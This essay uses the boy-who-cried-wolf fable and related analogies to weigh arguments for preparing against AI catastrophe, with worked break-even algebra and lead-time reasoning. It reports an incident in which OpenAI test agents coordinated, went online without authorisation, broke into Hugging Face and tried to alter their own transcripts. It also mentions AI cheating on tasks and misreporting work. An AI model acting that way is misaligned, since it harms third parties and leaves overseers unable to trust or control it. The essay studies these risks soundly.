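# The wolf analogy for AI risk: preparing for a danger that has not yet appeared

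## The fable of the boy who cried wolf and its uses in the debate about AI

"The Boy Who Cried Wolf", one of Aesop's fables, is the origin of the English phrase "to cry wolf". People often cite it when arguing about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Some use it to defend preparing for a danger that nobody has yet seen, while others use it to argue that the people who warn about AI have been wrong before and that the public should discount their next warnings.

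### The story and the phrase

In the Library of Congress' *The Shepherd Boy & the Wolf*, a boy tends his master's sheep beside a dark forest. His master has told him to call if a wolf attacks, and the villagers will come and drive it away. The boy has seen nothing that even looks like a wolf, but he is bored, so he runs toward the village shouting "Wolf!" and laughs at the people who come to help. A few days later he does it again. Then one evening a wolf attacks the flock. The villagers hear the boy but don't come, and the wolf kills many sheep before slipping back into the forest. The moral is that nobody believes liars, even when they tell the truth.

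People who quote the fable tend to forget that the boy's false alarms are lies rather than honest mistakes, and that a wolf does come in the end. It kills the sheep even though the villagers had a good reason to ignore the boy.

The boy's two tricks were false alarms. A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by harm, even if the warning was reasonable at the time. The last evening was a miss, which is harm that arrives without a warning or, as here, without a response to one.

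The phrase no longer always implies lying. The Phrase Finder's *cry wolf* gives the older sense, to raise a false alarm intentionally. Merriam-Webster's *cry wolf* has only "to give alarm unnecessarily", which an honest and careful person might do. According to Dictionary.com's *cry wolf*, English speakers have applied the expression to any false alarm since the mid-1800s. Samuel Croxall, who published an English Aesop in the eighteenth century, had already used the fable to complain about political alarmists. One usage example in Thesaurus.com's *cry wolf* involves no suspicion of lying. It comes from a 2024 newspaper report on when to declare a drought, in which the speaker did not want to cry wolf too soon or to wait "until the wolf's eating you".

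"Crying wolf" can mean lying about a danger or raising a false alarm honestly. A liar has done wrong whatever happens afterwards, but someone who raised an honest false alarm may have done nothing wrong, depending on what they knew at the time. When critics say that AI researchers have cried wolf, it is often unclear which they mean, and the phrase makes the researchers look somewhat dishonest either way.

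### Four uses of the fable in arguments about AI

No single writer seems to have brought the fable into the AI debate, and the reading most sympathetic to people who give warnings is also used on other subjects. BusinessGreen's *The real message from the parable of the boy who cried wolf* applies the fable to climate change and takes its message to be that there was a wolf. In this version, the boy tries to mend the fence, nobody helps him, and the wolves come in greater numbers than before.

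Some people in the AI debate use the fable to say that the danger is real even though it has not yet appeared. In *Should we cry "wolf"?*, a discussion on GreaterWrong, which mirrors the forum LessWrong, a commenter recommends truthfully crying "let's prepare for real wolf", because developers "clearly didn't train the miniature one well enough". The commenter seems to regard present-day AI as a small relative of something dangerous that does not yet exist, and its faults as a reason to prepare. Someone in the same discussion complains that the metaphor hurts more than it helps, since real villagers would hardly behave like those in the fable, and says that people should propose a specific action and analyse its likely effects.

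A low chance of harm can also justify an alarm. In Kat Woods's *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (2022), the boy reports a 5% chance of a wolf instead of claiming that one has come. A boy who warns of small risks expects that no wolf will appear after most of his warnings. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, defends repeated warnings by weighing the harm done by a needless alarm against the loss of the flock.

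Posting a lookout is different from raising an alarm. In a quip attributed to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, someone proposes stationing a boy with the sheep, and a person who sees no wolves objects and tells them to stop crying wolf. Similarly, someone who wants independent testers to check AI systems for dangerous abilities has not claimed that any system has them.

Critics who call warnings about AI false alarms are using the fable in its most familiar form. This accusation became prominent again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Ioan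 Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, replied that neither man had offered evidence, and that technology executives had for years been announcing mass unemployment and unimaginable risks, none of which had happened. He accuses them of "criti-hype", the use of exaggerated self-criticism to advertise a product's power.

Jones therefore uses the phrase in its old sense, to mean that the boy is deceiving the village for gain. His article appeared on the website of Pull The Plug, a campaign that warns about the harms of AI, so the charge does not come only from enthusiasts for the technology. Other critics do not discuss motive. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, places the fear of AI in a line of confident twentieth-century predictions of ruinous war. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York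 Times*, has said that people discount the warnings because new systems keep appearing without ending the world.

A warning about the next ten years cannot count as a false alarm until the ten years have passed. Jones's list of failed warnings runs from five years ago to "yesterday", and the most recent ones may still come true.

### The parts of the story

The boy stands for the people who warn about AI, among them Coxon, Hubinger and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) lists three possibilities: they could be spectacularly wrong, exaggerating for the sake of relevance or funding, or right. Only those who exaggerate would resemble Aesop's boy. The fable also has no parallel to the fact that many of them work or have worked for companies trying to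 build the thing they warn about.

In the AI debate, the villagers stand for the public, journalists and legislators, who must decide whether to act on a warning. Aesop's villagers have good reason to ignore the boy, who has lied to them before. James Grimmelmann's retelling, *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, which does not mention AI, blames the villagers instead. They find no wolf the first time, one at the far end of the clearing the second time, and one walking about doing nothing the third time. Each time they explain the matter away and record the boy as a liar. After the wolf eats him, they agree that it was his own fault. The retelling is useful as a caution about judging past warnings, since people who count a warning as false when the danger was real but distant will overcount false alarms.

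In the fable, the villagers lose only their flock, which is property. They survive and can hire a more truthful boy. If the harm is human extinction, nobody is left to learn from the mistake. The philosopher Carissa Véliz says, in an interview for The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), that the people who carry most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions. She compares those who gamble with other people's lives in this way to the bankers in the financial crisis of 2008.

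In Aesop's fable, the boy's master puts him in the pasture both to keep watch and to raise the alarm. In the AI debate, these two jobs are separate. A research group such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do, is a lookout and can publish its measurements without raising an alarm.

### What the wolf is

In most versions the wolf is a superintelligence outside human control. A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport summarises the fear of Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that such systems would be so much smarter than people that nobody could contain them. They would then kill people out of indifference, much as builders of a skyscraper destroy an ant heap on the site. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls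 to Halt AI Race Grow* notes that Donald Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, which has existed for years.

The AI systems of late 2026 are not superintelligent by the stricter definition. In September, Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* acknowledged that the leading models are impressive at writing, coding and mathematics, but said they fall short in consistent reasoning, long-term planning, factual consistency and reliable performance outside their training data. They also depend on electricity, cooling, scarce chips and technicians, all of which people can withdraw.

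That list keeps changing. According to The Business Times, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tests as they had a year earlier, partly because the models had become better at helping to improve their successors. This rate does not show how far off superintelligence is, or whether present methods will lead to it. Even the people most alarmed by such figures still place the wolf in the future. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, for example, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving".

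Existing AI systems also do harm, so some warnings are about a wolf that is already among the sheep. The Business Times mentions a surge of attacks by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, for which companies were badly unprepared.

### Absent wolves and unprecedented ones

A hazard is something that could cause harm, whether or not it exists yet. The fable makes it easy to confuse hazards that already exist with those that do not yet exist.

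When the boy in Aesop's fable first shouts, there is no wolf in the pasture, but everyone in the village knows what a wolf is, what it eats and how to drive it off. The boy's master has used that knowledge to prepare. He has told the boy to call if a wolf comes, and he counts on the villagers to respond. Nobody in the story objects that this is premature. The villagers could also draw on past experience, such as how many winters brought wolves and whether a fence helped.

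Superintelligence outside human control would be an unprecedented hazard, so there are no earlier cases to count. The evidence has to come from reasoning about how such a system would behave, from trends in what AI can do, and from the faults of weaker systems, which are like the commenter's miniature wolf.

The columnist Ross Douthat noticed the same gap in another animal story. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) opens with sparrows who set out to raise an owl as their servant before they have learned how to tame one. Douthat remarks that the sparrows at least know roughly what an owl is, as does the reader, who can easily imagine what an untamed one would do. A superintelligence has no existing analogue that people could observe and learn to fear, and those who warn of it cannot give "a clear description of the claws and beak". Yudkowsky's ant analogy is an attempt to fill this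 gap. It makes it easier to see how a more capable species might destroy a less capable one without malice, but the means remain as vague as before.

Aesop's villagers distrust the boy, but they never question whether there are wolves. Some writers do doubt the danger in the AI debate. Newport, whose later essay is called *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, objects to the idea of superintelligence itself, and Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* treats the whole scenario as a familiar device of science fiction. The villagers know about wolves from experience, so their preparations don't justify the same confidence about superintelligence, which nobody has experienced. Still, the lack of a precedent doesn't make a hazard unlikely, since everything that has ever happened for the first time lacked one.

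Some hazards associated with AI are of a known kind. Epidemics have happened before, so a virus designed with the help of AI would be a new way to cause a familiar harm. Codebreaking is also familiar. TechCentral.ie's *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate* describes fears in December 2026 that AI would soon break the encryption that banks and governments rely on. Harms of a known kind may teach people little about unprecedented ones. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon. After such an attack, AI companies might argue that the real danger had always been the wrong people using AI, and ask for permission to build a stronger system for defence.

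The difference also affects what anyone can mean by a probability of harm, which must specify both the harm and the period in which it might happen. Prospect gives Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent as an estimate for the next decade; The Irish Times gives what looks like the same estimate as a chance of extinction by 2030, a far more alarming claim. The Irish Times also reports that nine forecasters in 2023 put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 per cent, while a larger study, with 89 forecasters of proven skill as well as other experts, put the chance of extinction by the end of this century at 0.38 per cent. The different harms and dates explain part of that gap, though probably not all of it.

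Véliz takes the disagreement between estimates as a sign that "we are clueless" and that we can learn little about the world from the numbers. A village could narrow a disagreement about wolves by counting attacks, but estimates for a hazard that has never existed rest on judgement, so she has good grounds for treating any single one lightly. Yet she also thinks the lower estimates are probably closer to the truth, so she does not regard all the estimates as equally good.

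## The case for preparing before the danger is present

People can justify preparing for a superintelligence now without knowing the exact probability that one will do harm. Villagers can decide to build a fence without knowing exactly how likely wolves are, as long as they know wolves are likely enough to justify the price. Even a low probability is enough if the flock is valuable and the fence is cheap.

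### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The hazard could plausibly arise from present conditions.
2. The loss would be very large or irreversible.
3. Preparation takes longer than the warning the hazard will give.
4. Preparation costs less than the loss it can be expected to avert.
5. Therefore preparation should start now.

The reason to prepare at all comes from comparing the burden of preparing with the harm of being unprepared. The plausibility of the danger and the size of the possible loss matter because they affect that comparison. The premise about timing explains why preparation should begin before anyone has seen the wolf.

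The argument's premises do not require the hazard to exist already, or even to be likely to appear, so pointing out that no superintelligence exists today does not answer it. An effective objection would show that the preparations would be useless or that there will be plenty of warning. The argument fails in Aesop's fable because the villagers live close enough to come running when the boy calls, so they have no reason to turn out before the wolf appears.

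### How the hazard could arise from present AI

Calling a hazard plausible requires describing how it would come about and pointing to signs that the process has begun. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) attempts both. Its 22 authors include Hinton and his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but also Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who work for companies building the systems in question.

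The paper describes a loop in which AI systems take over research and development (R&D) inside AI companies, giving each company a larger and faster research staff. That staff produces better AI systems, which take over more of the research. This could cause an intelligence explosion, in which advances that would have taken years arrive within months or less. The paper concentrates on software because a company can use an improved system almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. The paper estimates that once AI systems match expert researchers at running costs like today's, the computers of a single leading company could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands.

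Chan and colleagues rely largely on what companies report about themselves for signs that the loop has started. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. But Chan and colleagues also note that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

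For an AI company with millions of artificial researchers to count as a wolf, the argument also needs a reason to think that people might lose control of what those researchers build. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave one to a US Senate subcommittee in *AI Regulation* (Russell, 2023). He argued that the main difficulty is "the King Midas problem", in which a system pursues a fixed objective that its designers have specified wrongly. His example is the social media algorithm, which companies trained to maximise clicks and which learned to do so by manipulating users. He added that nobody even knows what the objectives of large language models such as ChatGPT are.

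Chan and colleagues cite the Hugging Face incident as an early case of AI systems escaping their limits. OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 agents to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without authorisation. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

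This is good evidence that agents will exceed the scope of a task, but weaker evidence that they could escape human control for good. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* summarises the International AI Safety Report 2026, in which experts concluded that present systems are not good enough at the things this would require, such as evading monitoring, pursuing long-term plans and resisting shutdown. The experts disagreed about how likely a loss of control is, but thought the possible consequences warranted preparation.

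The losses that concern Chan and colleagues range up to human extinction, but they also include outcomes that need not kill anyone. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, or a few people with privileged access to the best systems might escape the control of every institution that now restrains them. If nobody could remove them afterwards, that loss would also be irreversible.

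### The break-even rule

Simple algebra shows how likely a hazard must be for a precaution to be worth its cost. Suppose the precaution costs the village C whether or not a wolf comes. Let p be the probability that a wolf comes, L the loss if it comes and the village has done nothing, and r the share of that loss that the precaution averts.

A village that does nothing has an expected loss of pL, the loss multiplied by its probability. A village that takes the precaution pays C and keeps an expected loss of p(1 − r)L, the part that the precaution fails to prevent. Taking the precaution is the cheaper course when

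C + p(1 − r)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − r)L from both sides leaves C < prL, and dividing by rL gives

p > C/(rL)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the chance of harm above which a precaution is worth its cost.

Katja Grace's defence of repeated warnings is a special case of this rule. She supposes that losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a needless alarm, and that answering the alarm saves the flock. Then r is 1, L is 100 times C, and the break-even probability is 1 per cent, so the village can accept ninety-nine false alarms for each real wolf. Kat Woods's boy reports a 5 per cent chance of a wolf, which is well above that threshold. By answering twenty such alarms, the village loses 20C and on average saves one flock, worth 100C.

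Grace's figure depends on the villagers saving the whole flock every time. If they arrive late and save half of it, the break-even probability doubles to 2 per cent, and the village should tolerate only forty-nine false alarms per wolf. If they save a tenth, the break-even probability rises to 10 per cent. If they save a hundredth, answering the alarm isn't worth the trouble even when the wolf is certain to be there. A precaution may also make things worse, for example if the villagers leave the gate open as they rush out, and then no probability of a wolf justifies it.

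For AI, r is probably the hardest of these quantities to estimate, since nobody has tested a precaution on a superintelligence. Supporters of preparation can answer that L is so large that even a small r is enough. Critics object that this argument proves too much, because with a large enough L, almost any precaution against almost any danger passes the test.

The cost also varies enormously between precautions. Russell told the senators that "there is no tradeoff between safety and innovation", which would make C close to nothing. That may be roughly true of a rule that companies must report how far they have automated their research, but it can hardly be true of halting AI development, because in the same statement he valued machines that match or exceed human abilities in every relevant dimension at 14 quadrillion dollars or more.

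If the 14 quadrillion dollars is a present value, then postponing all of it by one year, at a discount rate of 3 per cent, would cost about 400 trillion dollars, several times what the world produces in a year. If a year's halt removed a tenth of the danger, and the only loss in a catastrophe were the same 14 quadrillion dollars, the halt would break even at a probability of catastrophe of about 29 per cent. This calculation leaves out human lives, and counting them would lower the break-even probability, perhaps by a great deal. Even so, a person with a single view of how dangerous AI is could consistently support the reporting rule and have doubts about the halt.

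### When the people who warn are not the people who pay

Grace's calculation treats the village as one person with one set of losses. A commenter replied that a wolf may do the shepherd a hundred times as much harm as an alarm does, but may do his neighbours only ten times as much. The neighbours don't own the sheep. They might lose a source of mutton, but answering an alarm also takes them away from their own work.

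The break-even probability is then different for each side:

| Share of the loss averted (r) | Shepherd, who would lose 100 times his cost | Villagers, who would lose 10 times their cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 100% | never worthwhile |

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a wolf, and a prompt response to an alarm would save every sheep. The shepherd loses 1 unit of value by raising the alarm and expects to save 5, so he should raise it. The villagers lose 1 by answering it and expect to save 0.5, so they should stay at home. Each side will be annoyed with the other, even though the shepherd is honest, the villagers are being sensible, and both may agree exactly on how likely the wolf is.

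The shepherd's calculation holds only if the villagers come, because an alarm that nobody answers prevents no harm. If both sides measure their costs in the same money, he can pay them to come and still be better off, since his expected gain of 4 is much larger than their expected shortfall of one half. Without some arrangement of that kind, a person can be right to give a warning even though the people who must act on it expect to lose by doing so.

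The comparison with AI is inexact because extinction would kill everyone, so legislators and the public have at least as much to lose as the researchers who warn them. The parties differ mostly in what they would give up to prevent it. An AI company that halts its work gives up revenue, while the benefit goes to some eight billion people, nearly all of whom give up much less. If the company weighs its lost revenue against only its own share of the harm from extinction, it will set the break-even probability far higher than the public would. Carissa Véliz describes the same situation from the public's side when she complains about people who gamble with other people's lives.

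Rivalry also lowers r, because a company or country that stops alone may avert very little if the others carry on. Common Dreams reports the familiar argument that the United States must not let China develop superintelligence first. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up and supports a temporary global pause, answers that China is worried too and that it is too early to give up on international policy. An agreement would raise r for everyone who joined, so a pause might be worthwhile for several countries together even if none should undertake it alone.

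### Lead time

The case for acting before the wolf appears depends on lead time, the time a precaution takes to put in place. The break-even rule does not specify when the village should pay. If a precaution works instantly, the villagers can wait until they see the wolf and save their money in the meantime.

Suppose that a fence takes three years to build, that the villagers will get a day's notice of a wolf, and that there is a 10 per cent chance of a wolf arriving within the three years. If they wait for the notice, the fence will not be ready in time. If they start today, the fence will protect the flock from any wolf that comes after the third year, but they still run the 10 per cent risk while it is unfinished. Only something quicker, such as a dog, can help them against a wolf that comes before then.

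If the danger is the same each year, a village that starts its fence today has a 10 per cent chance of a wolf coming before the fence is ready. The chance rises to about 13 per cent if the village starts next year and 19 per cent if it starts in three years. A year's delay therefore adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of losing the flock. For a flock worth a hundred fences, that is an expected loss of about three fences, while waiting can save at most one. For a flock worth ten fences, the expected loss is about a third of a fence, so waiting could be sensible if the village had a better than roughly one-in-three chance of learning during the year that no wolf can come.

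A long lead time means that people should account for the risk they run while waiting and should not wait until they see the wolf, though it does not always mean that they should start immediately.

For AI, the premise about timing is that the warning could be short and the preparations are slow. Chan and colleagues support the first part with a measure called the returns to research effort, which compares the growth of the research workforce with the increasing difficulty of finding new improvements. If the returns are below 1, progress slows even after AI has taken over all the research. At exactly 1 it continues at a steady pace, and above 1 it speeds up. They rely on an analysis by Ho and Whitfill, which found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If the returns stayed that high and nothing else held progress back, it would become ten times faster within about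 a year and a half of full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, which is less time than most legislatures need to pass a law.

Several obstacles might slow or prevent a software-driven explosion, though Chan and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about them. The limited data suggest that there would be no explosion if researchers needed proportionally more computing power for experiments as their systems grew, but nobody has established whether they do. Training time is another possible obstacle, since a leading system can take three months or more to train. The supply of text on the internet is also growing too slowly to support even the present rate of improvement beyond 2028, though AI systems can learn from their own attempts in mathematics and coding. If these obstacles turn out to be serious, the warning period could last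 for years.

The case is stronger for preparations that take a long time. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and inject vaccines. Companies also use their most advanced systems internally first, so legislators depend on them to learn what is happening and might get less warning than people inside the companies. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare in advance and activate those preparations as evidence emerges, much as a village might put up fence posts now and decide later whether to hang the gate.

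### The sparrows and the owl

The sparrows in Bostrom's (2014) *The unfinished fable of the sparrows* make a different mistake from Aesop's villagers. Ross Douthat thought these sparrows were better informed than people are about AI. Tired after days of nest-building, they imagine how easy life would be with an owl to build their nests, look after the old and the young, give advice and watch for the neighbourhood cat. Pastus, the elder, proposes sending out scouts for an abandoned owlet or an egg.

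Only Scronkfinkle, a one-eyed sparrow "with a fretful temperament", objects. He asks whether they should first think about how to tame an owl. Pastus replies that taming an owl sounds very hard and that finding an egg will be hard enough, so they should start with the egg. The flock flies off to look for one.

Unlike the villagers, who don't choose whether a wolf comes, the sparrows bring the owl home themselves because they expect to benefit from it. The probability of harm therefore depends partly on their decisions, and one possible precaution is to stay at home. But then they would have no owl to protect them from the cat, which already exists. Both points apply to AI, which companies are building on purpose and expect to produce new medicines and many other benefits.

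Pastus may be right that finding an egg is hard, but he is wrong to treat the order of finding and taming as unimportant. If taming takes longer than an owlet takes to grow up, the sparrows will run out of time even if they begin the moment the egg hatches.

Preparation is difficult in Bostrom's fable, however. Two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming and soon find that Pastus was right about the difficulty, "especially in the absence of an actual owl to practice on". They carry on, afraid that the flock will return with an egg before they have an answer. Bostrom ends the fable there, leaving open whether their work did any good. Hard problems take longer, which is a reason to begin early. But the difficulty also suggests that early work may achieve little, because the sparrows cannot test any of their ideas. The break-even rule represents this as a low r.

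### The message from the aliens

The other well-known analogy of this kind first appeared in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a newspaper article that Stephen Hawking published in 2014 with Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They ask whether, if a superior alien civilisation told us it would arrive in a few decades, we would just tell it to call when it got here and promise to leave the lights on. The four thought this was more or less what was happening with AI, and complained that few people outside a handful of non-profit institutes were doing serious research on the risks.

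Russell turned the message into an email in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). According to TIME's *Stuart Russell*, the aliens in this version announce that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. By the time he spoke to the Senate in July 2023, Russell thought humanity was back in the office and had read the email.

The story is aimed at people who accept that superintelligence may come but think it is too distant to worry about. Nobody who received a message that a superior civilisation was coming would put it aside for thirty years, because nobody would know how long it takes to prepare. People also could not count on outwitting such a civilisation, as they could a wolf.

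In the story, though, the aliens' arrival is a given, because they announce their own plans and presumably know them. The closest AI equivalent to their email is Alan Turing's 1951 remark, which Russell quoted to the senators, that once machines outstrip our powers "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Turing was making a prediction, and he could not know when or whether machines would get that far. The alien message is therefore a good reply to someone who says "not yet", but it doesn't answer someone who doubts that the danger is real.

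Russell thought that even a distant danger could arrive with little warning. The review *Russell's Human Compatible* quotes him as putting superintelligence about eighty years away, a more conservative guess than most AI researchers would make, and takes him to be asking only that a few people look into the problem. Yet Russell added that if a single conceptual breakthrough were all that was missing, superintelligent AI "could arrive quite suddenly". The premise about timing requires only that such a sudden arrival is possible, so a person can accept it while expecting a long wait.

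### Hinton and Wang on the year ahead

In the autumn of 2026, Hinton and Wang spoke of a single year. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senator Sanders had arranged a closed meeting for senators of both parties on 16 September, with Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident. NBC News published Hinton's remarks the next day. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026).

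Hinton told reporters that predictions for the arrival of superintelligence had fallen from 30 or 50 years to 10 or 20, and that many researchers now speak of only a few. He was not forecasting it within a year, and his one year makes sense as the time left to begin work on safeguards, if they take a few years to put in place. The published remarks include no estimate of how long safeguards take, so the deadline rests on his judgement. He explained the hurry by saying that AI had "reached the point where AI is designing better AI", that it would get out of control unless people did something, and that "we need to slow down".

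He also compared the Hugging Face breach to a "little Chernobyl". According to Mint's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time*, Representative Ted Lieu similarly said the breach showed how fast an imagined risk can become real. Lieu and a Republican colleague, Nathaniel Moran, have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the technical means to slow, pause or shut down a dangerous system. The bill reflects the lead-time argument, since developers would need to have those means ready before an emergency.

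Wang was responding to a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November, having found it with the help of the company's AI model Claude. Common Dreams still described the claim as unverified, but Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that develop and use proof-checking software certified it within about a day. Wang called the proof the work of an "alien mind that we don't understand", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'*.

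According to Raj's *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026), Wang's reasoning began with a surprise in December 2024, when AI models started to solve the hardest problems in a demanding mathematics competition for American school students. Wang concluded that raw intelligence no longer limited the models in ordinary work. They lacked specialised knowledge, context and practical skill, and over the next two years they acquired enough of these to become good at coding and cybersecurity. He expects the same to happen again at a higher level. He wrote that AI research is "much less intellectually demanding than solving the Riemann Hypothesis" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026), so AI could soon automate it and improve itself without human help.

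The proof is impressive evidence about mathematics, where software can check every step. Wang extends it to other fields by assuming that a system able to solve the harder problem can also solve the easier one. GPT-6's failures on research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete are a reason to doubt that assumption. Wang also names experimentation and "plumbing" among the remaining gaps. Those may be slow to close in fields such as biology, where progress may depend on results from the physical world, as Chan and colleagues point out. If so, people would have more time to prepare than Wang's year implies.

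In TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", and he criticised colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe. In a second post he wrote that "this path is not inevitable". As evidence of Meta's caution, he said that it had delayed its Muse model for months and that Mark Zuckerberg had called on all AI companies to devote most of their computing power to serving customers rather than to self-improvement.

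Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, broadly agreed with the statement but noticed that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or stop, or that governments should make it do so. Fithian proposed that training of new frontier models stop immediately and that an international deal be negotiated with China, which, he wrote, "would mean taking power out of industry leaders' hands". Wang is in an odd position for the shepherd in the analogy, because he runs one of the laboratories trying to build the technology he warns about and would bear much of the burden of responding to his own alarm.

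Elon Musk thought Wang was too late. "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived," he wrote on the same day. If so, the time to prepare beforehand has passed. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein disagreed with both. "There is no risk superintelligence is coming," she wrote, adding that the danger came from the "technofascists" who control the software.

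## The case that such warnings are premature

Prescod-Weinstein and others deny that a superintelligence is on its way. Other critics object that the case for preparing would justify almost any precaution, that the people who give the warnings benefit from them, or that the research behind the warnings is poor. These objections are largely independent of one another.

### Whether there is a wolf at all

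Everyone who hears the fable accepts that wolves exist. A speaker who compares superintelligence to a wolf therefore gets agreement on the disputed point without arguing for it.

Ross Douthat complained in *Fear of an A.I. Pundit* (2023) that nobody could describe the danger concretely. Elon Musk and others had just signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in large AI experiments. Douthat observed that people usually restrain a technology after they have seen what it does. The treaties banning nuclear tests came after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and it is hard to imagine persuading anyone in 1993 to regulate TikTok.

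Douthat then considered one possible danger himself, that a superintelligence could predict events far better than people can. The writer Scott Alexander had imagined an AI that gains control of North Korea by giving Kim Jong-un advice that is always right. Douthat doubts that any mind could do this. Early in the Syrian civil war, he says, an average pundit might have put the chance of Bashar al-Assad losing power within six months at 40 per cent, while the best forecasters put it below 25 per cent. They did better, but not by enough for a statesman to rely on them, and Douthat suspects that further increases in intelligence would improve predictions less and less.

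If he is right, an AI could not take over by foresight alone. It might still do so in other ways, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need to predict political events such as the fall of a dictator.

Newport went further in September 2026, writing that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that if it is possible, it is still many key innovations away. He regards the idea that AI will find those innovations by improving itself as an old trope that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with the technical details. The essay in Persuasion adds that virtually all real processes reach a point where they can't improve any further. That is probably true of AI too, but it matters where that point lies. Chess programs may also stop improving one day, but they are already far better than any human player.

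A reader replied to Newport that leading models had scored under 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a hard reasoning test, early in 2026 and had completely solved it by September. This slightly overstates the result. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the model scored 99.9 per cent using features that OpenAI had designed and 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard set-up. Either score is an enormous rise in about six months. Another reader answered that such benchmarks check well-contained knowledge and do not measure raw intelligence.

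Newport's claims are not equally strong. He says nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, but that ignorance doesn't justify confident dismissal any more than it justifies confident alarm. He also forecasts that superintelligence is many innovations away, and fast progress is evidence against that forecast but doesn't refute it. The argument for preparing requires only that the hazard be plausible. Douthat himself concedes that the missing description "doesn't make their arguments wrong", and that the uncertainty could even make superintelligence more worth fearing.

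Still, the critics are right that the analogy is not evidence of danger. It can explain why someone might prepare for a wolf before seeing one, but anyone who uses it needs a separate argument that there could be a wolf. Douthat's complaint also bears on the value of precautions. Villagers can decide how high to build a fence because they know roughly how high a wolf can jump.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

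Pascal's mugging is an extreme version of the complaint that the break-even rule proves too much. Eliezer Yudkowsky named it in 2007, and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*.

A mugger who has forgotten his gun meets Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that believing in God is a good bet. Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims to have magical powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for the wallet. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the man will keep his word, at one in 10 quadrillion. His expected gain is then

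1,000 quadrillion × 1/(10 quadrillion) = 100 happy days

and his cost is one. He can find no flaw in the mathematics, so he hands over the wallet.

Nearly everyone thinks Pascal has gone wrong, but it is hard to say where. He could insist on a lower probability, but the mugger could then promise more. Yudkowsky's post *Pascal's Mugging* explains why the mugger can always promise enough. In the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation, 3^^3 is already about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes. If Pascal lowers his probability only in line with the length of the mugger's description, a few extra symbols will always increase the prize faster than they reduce its probability.

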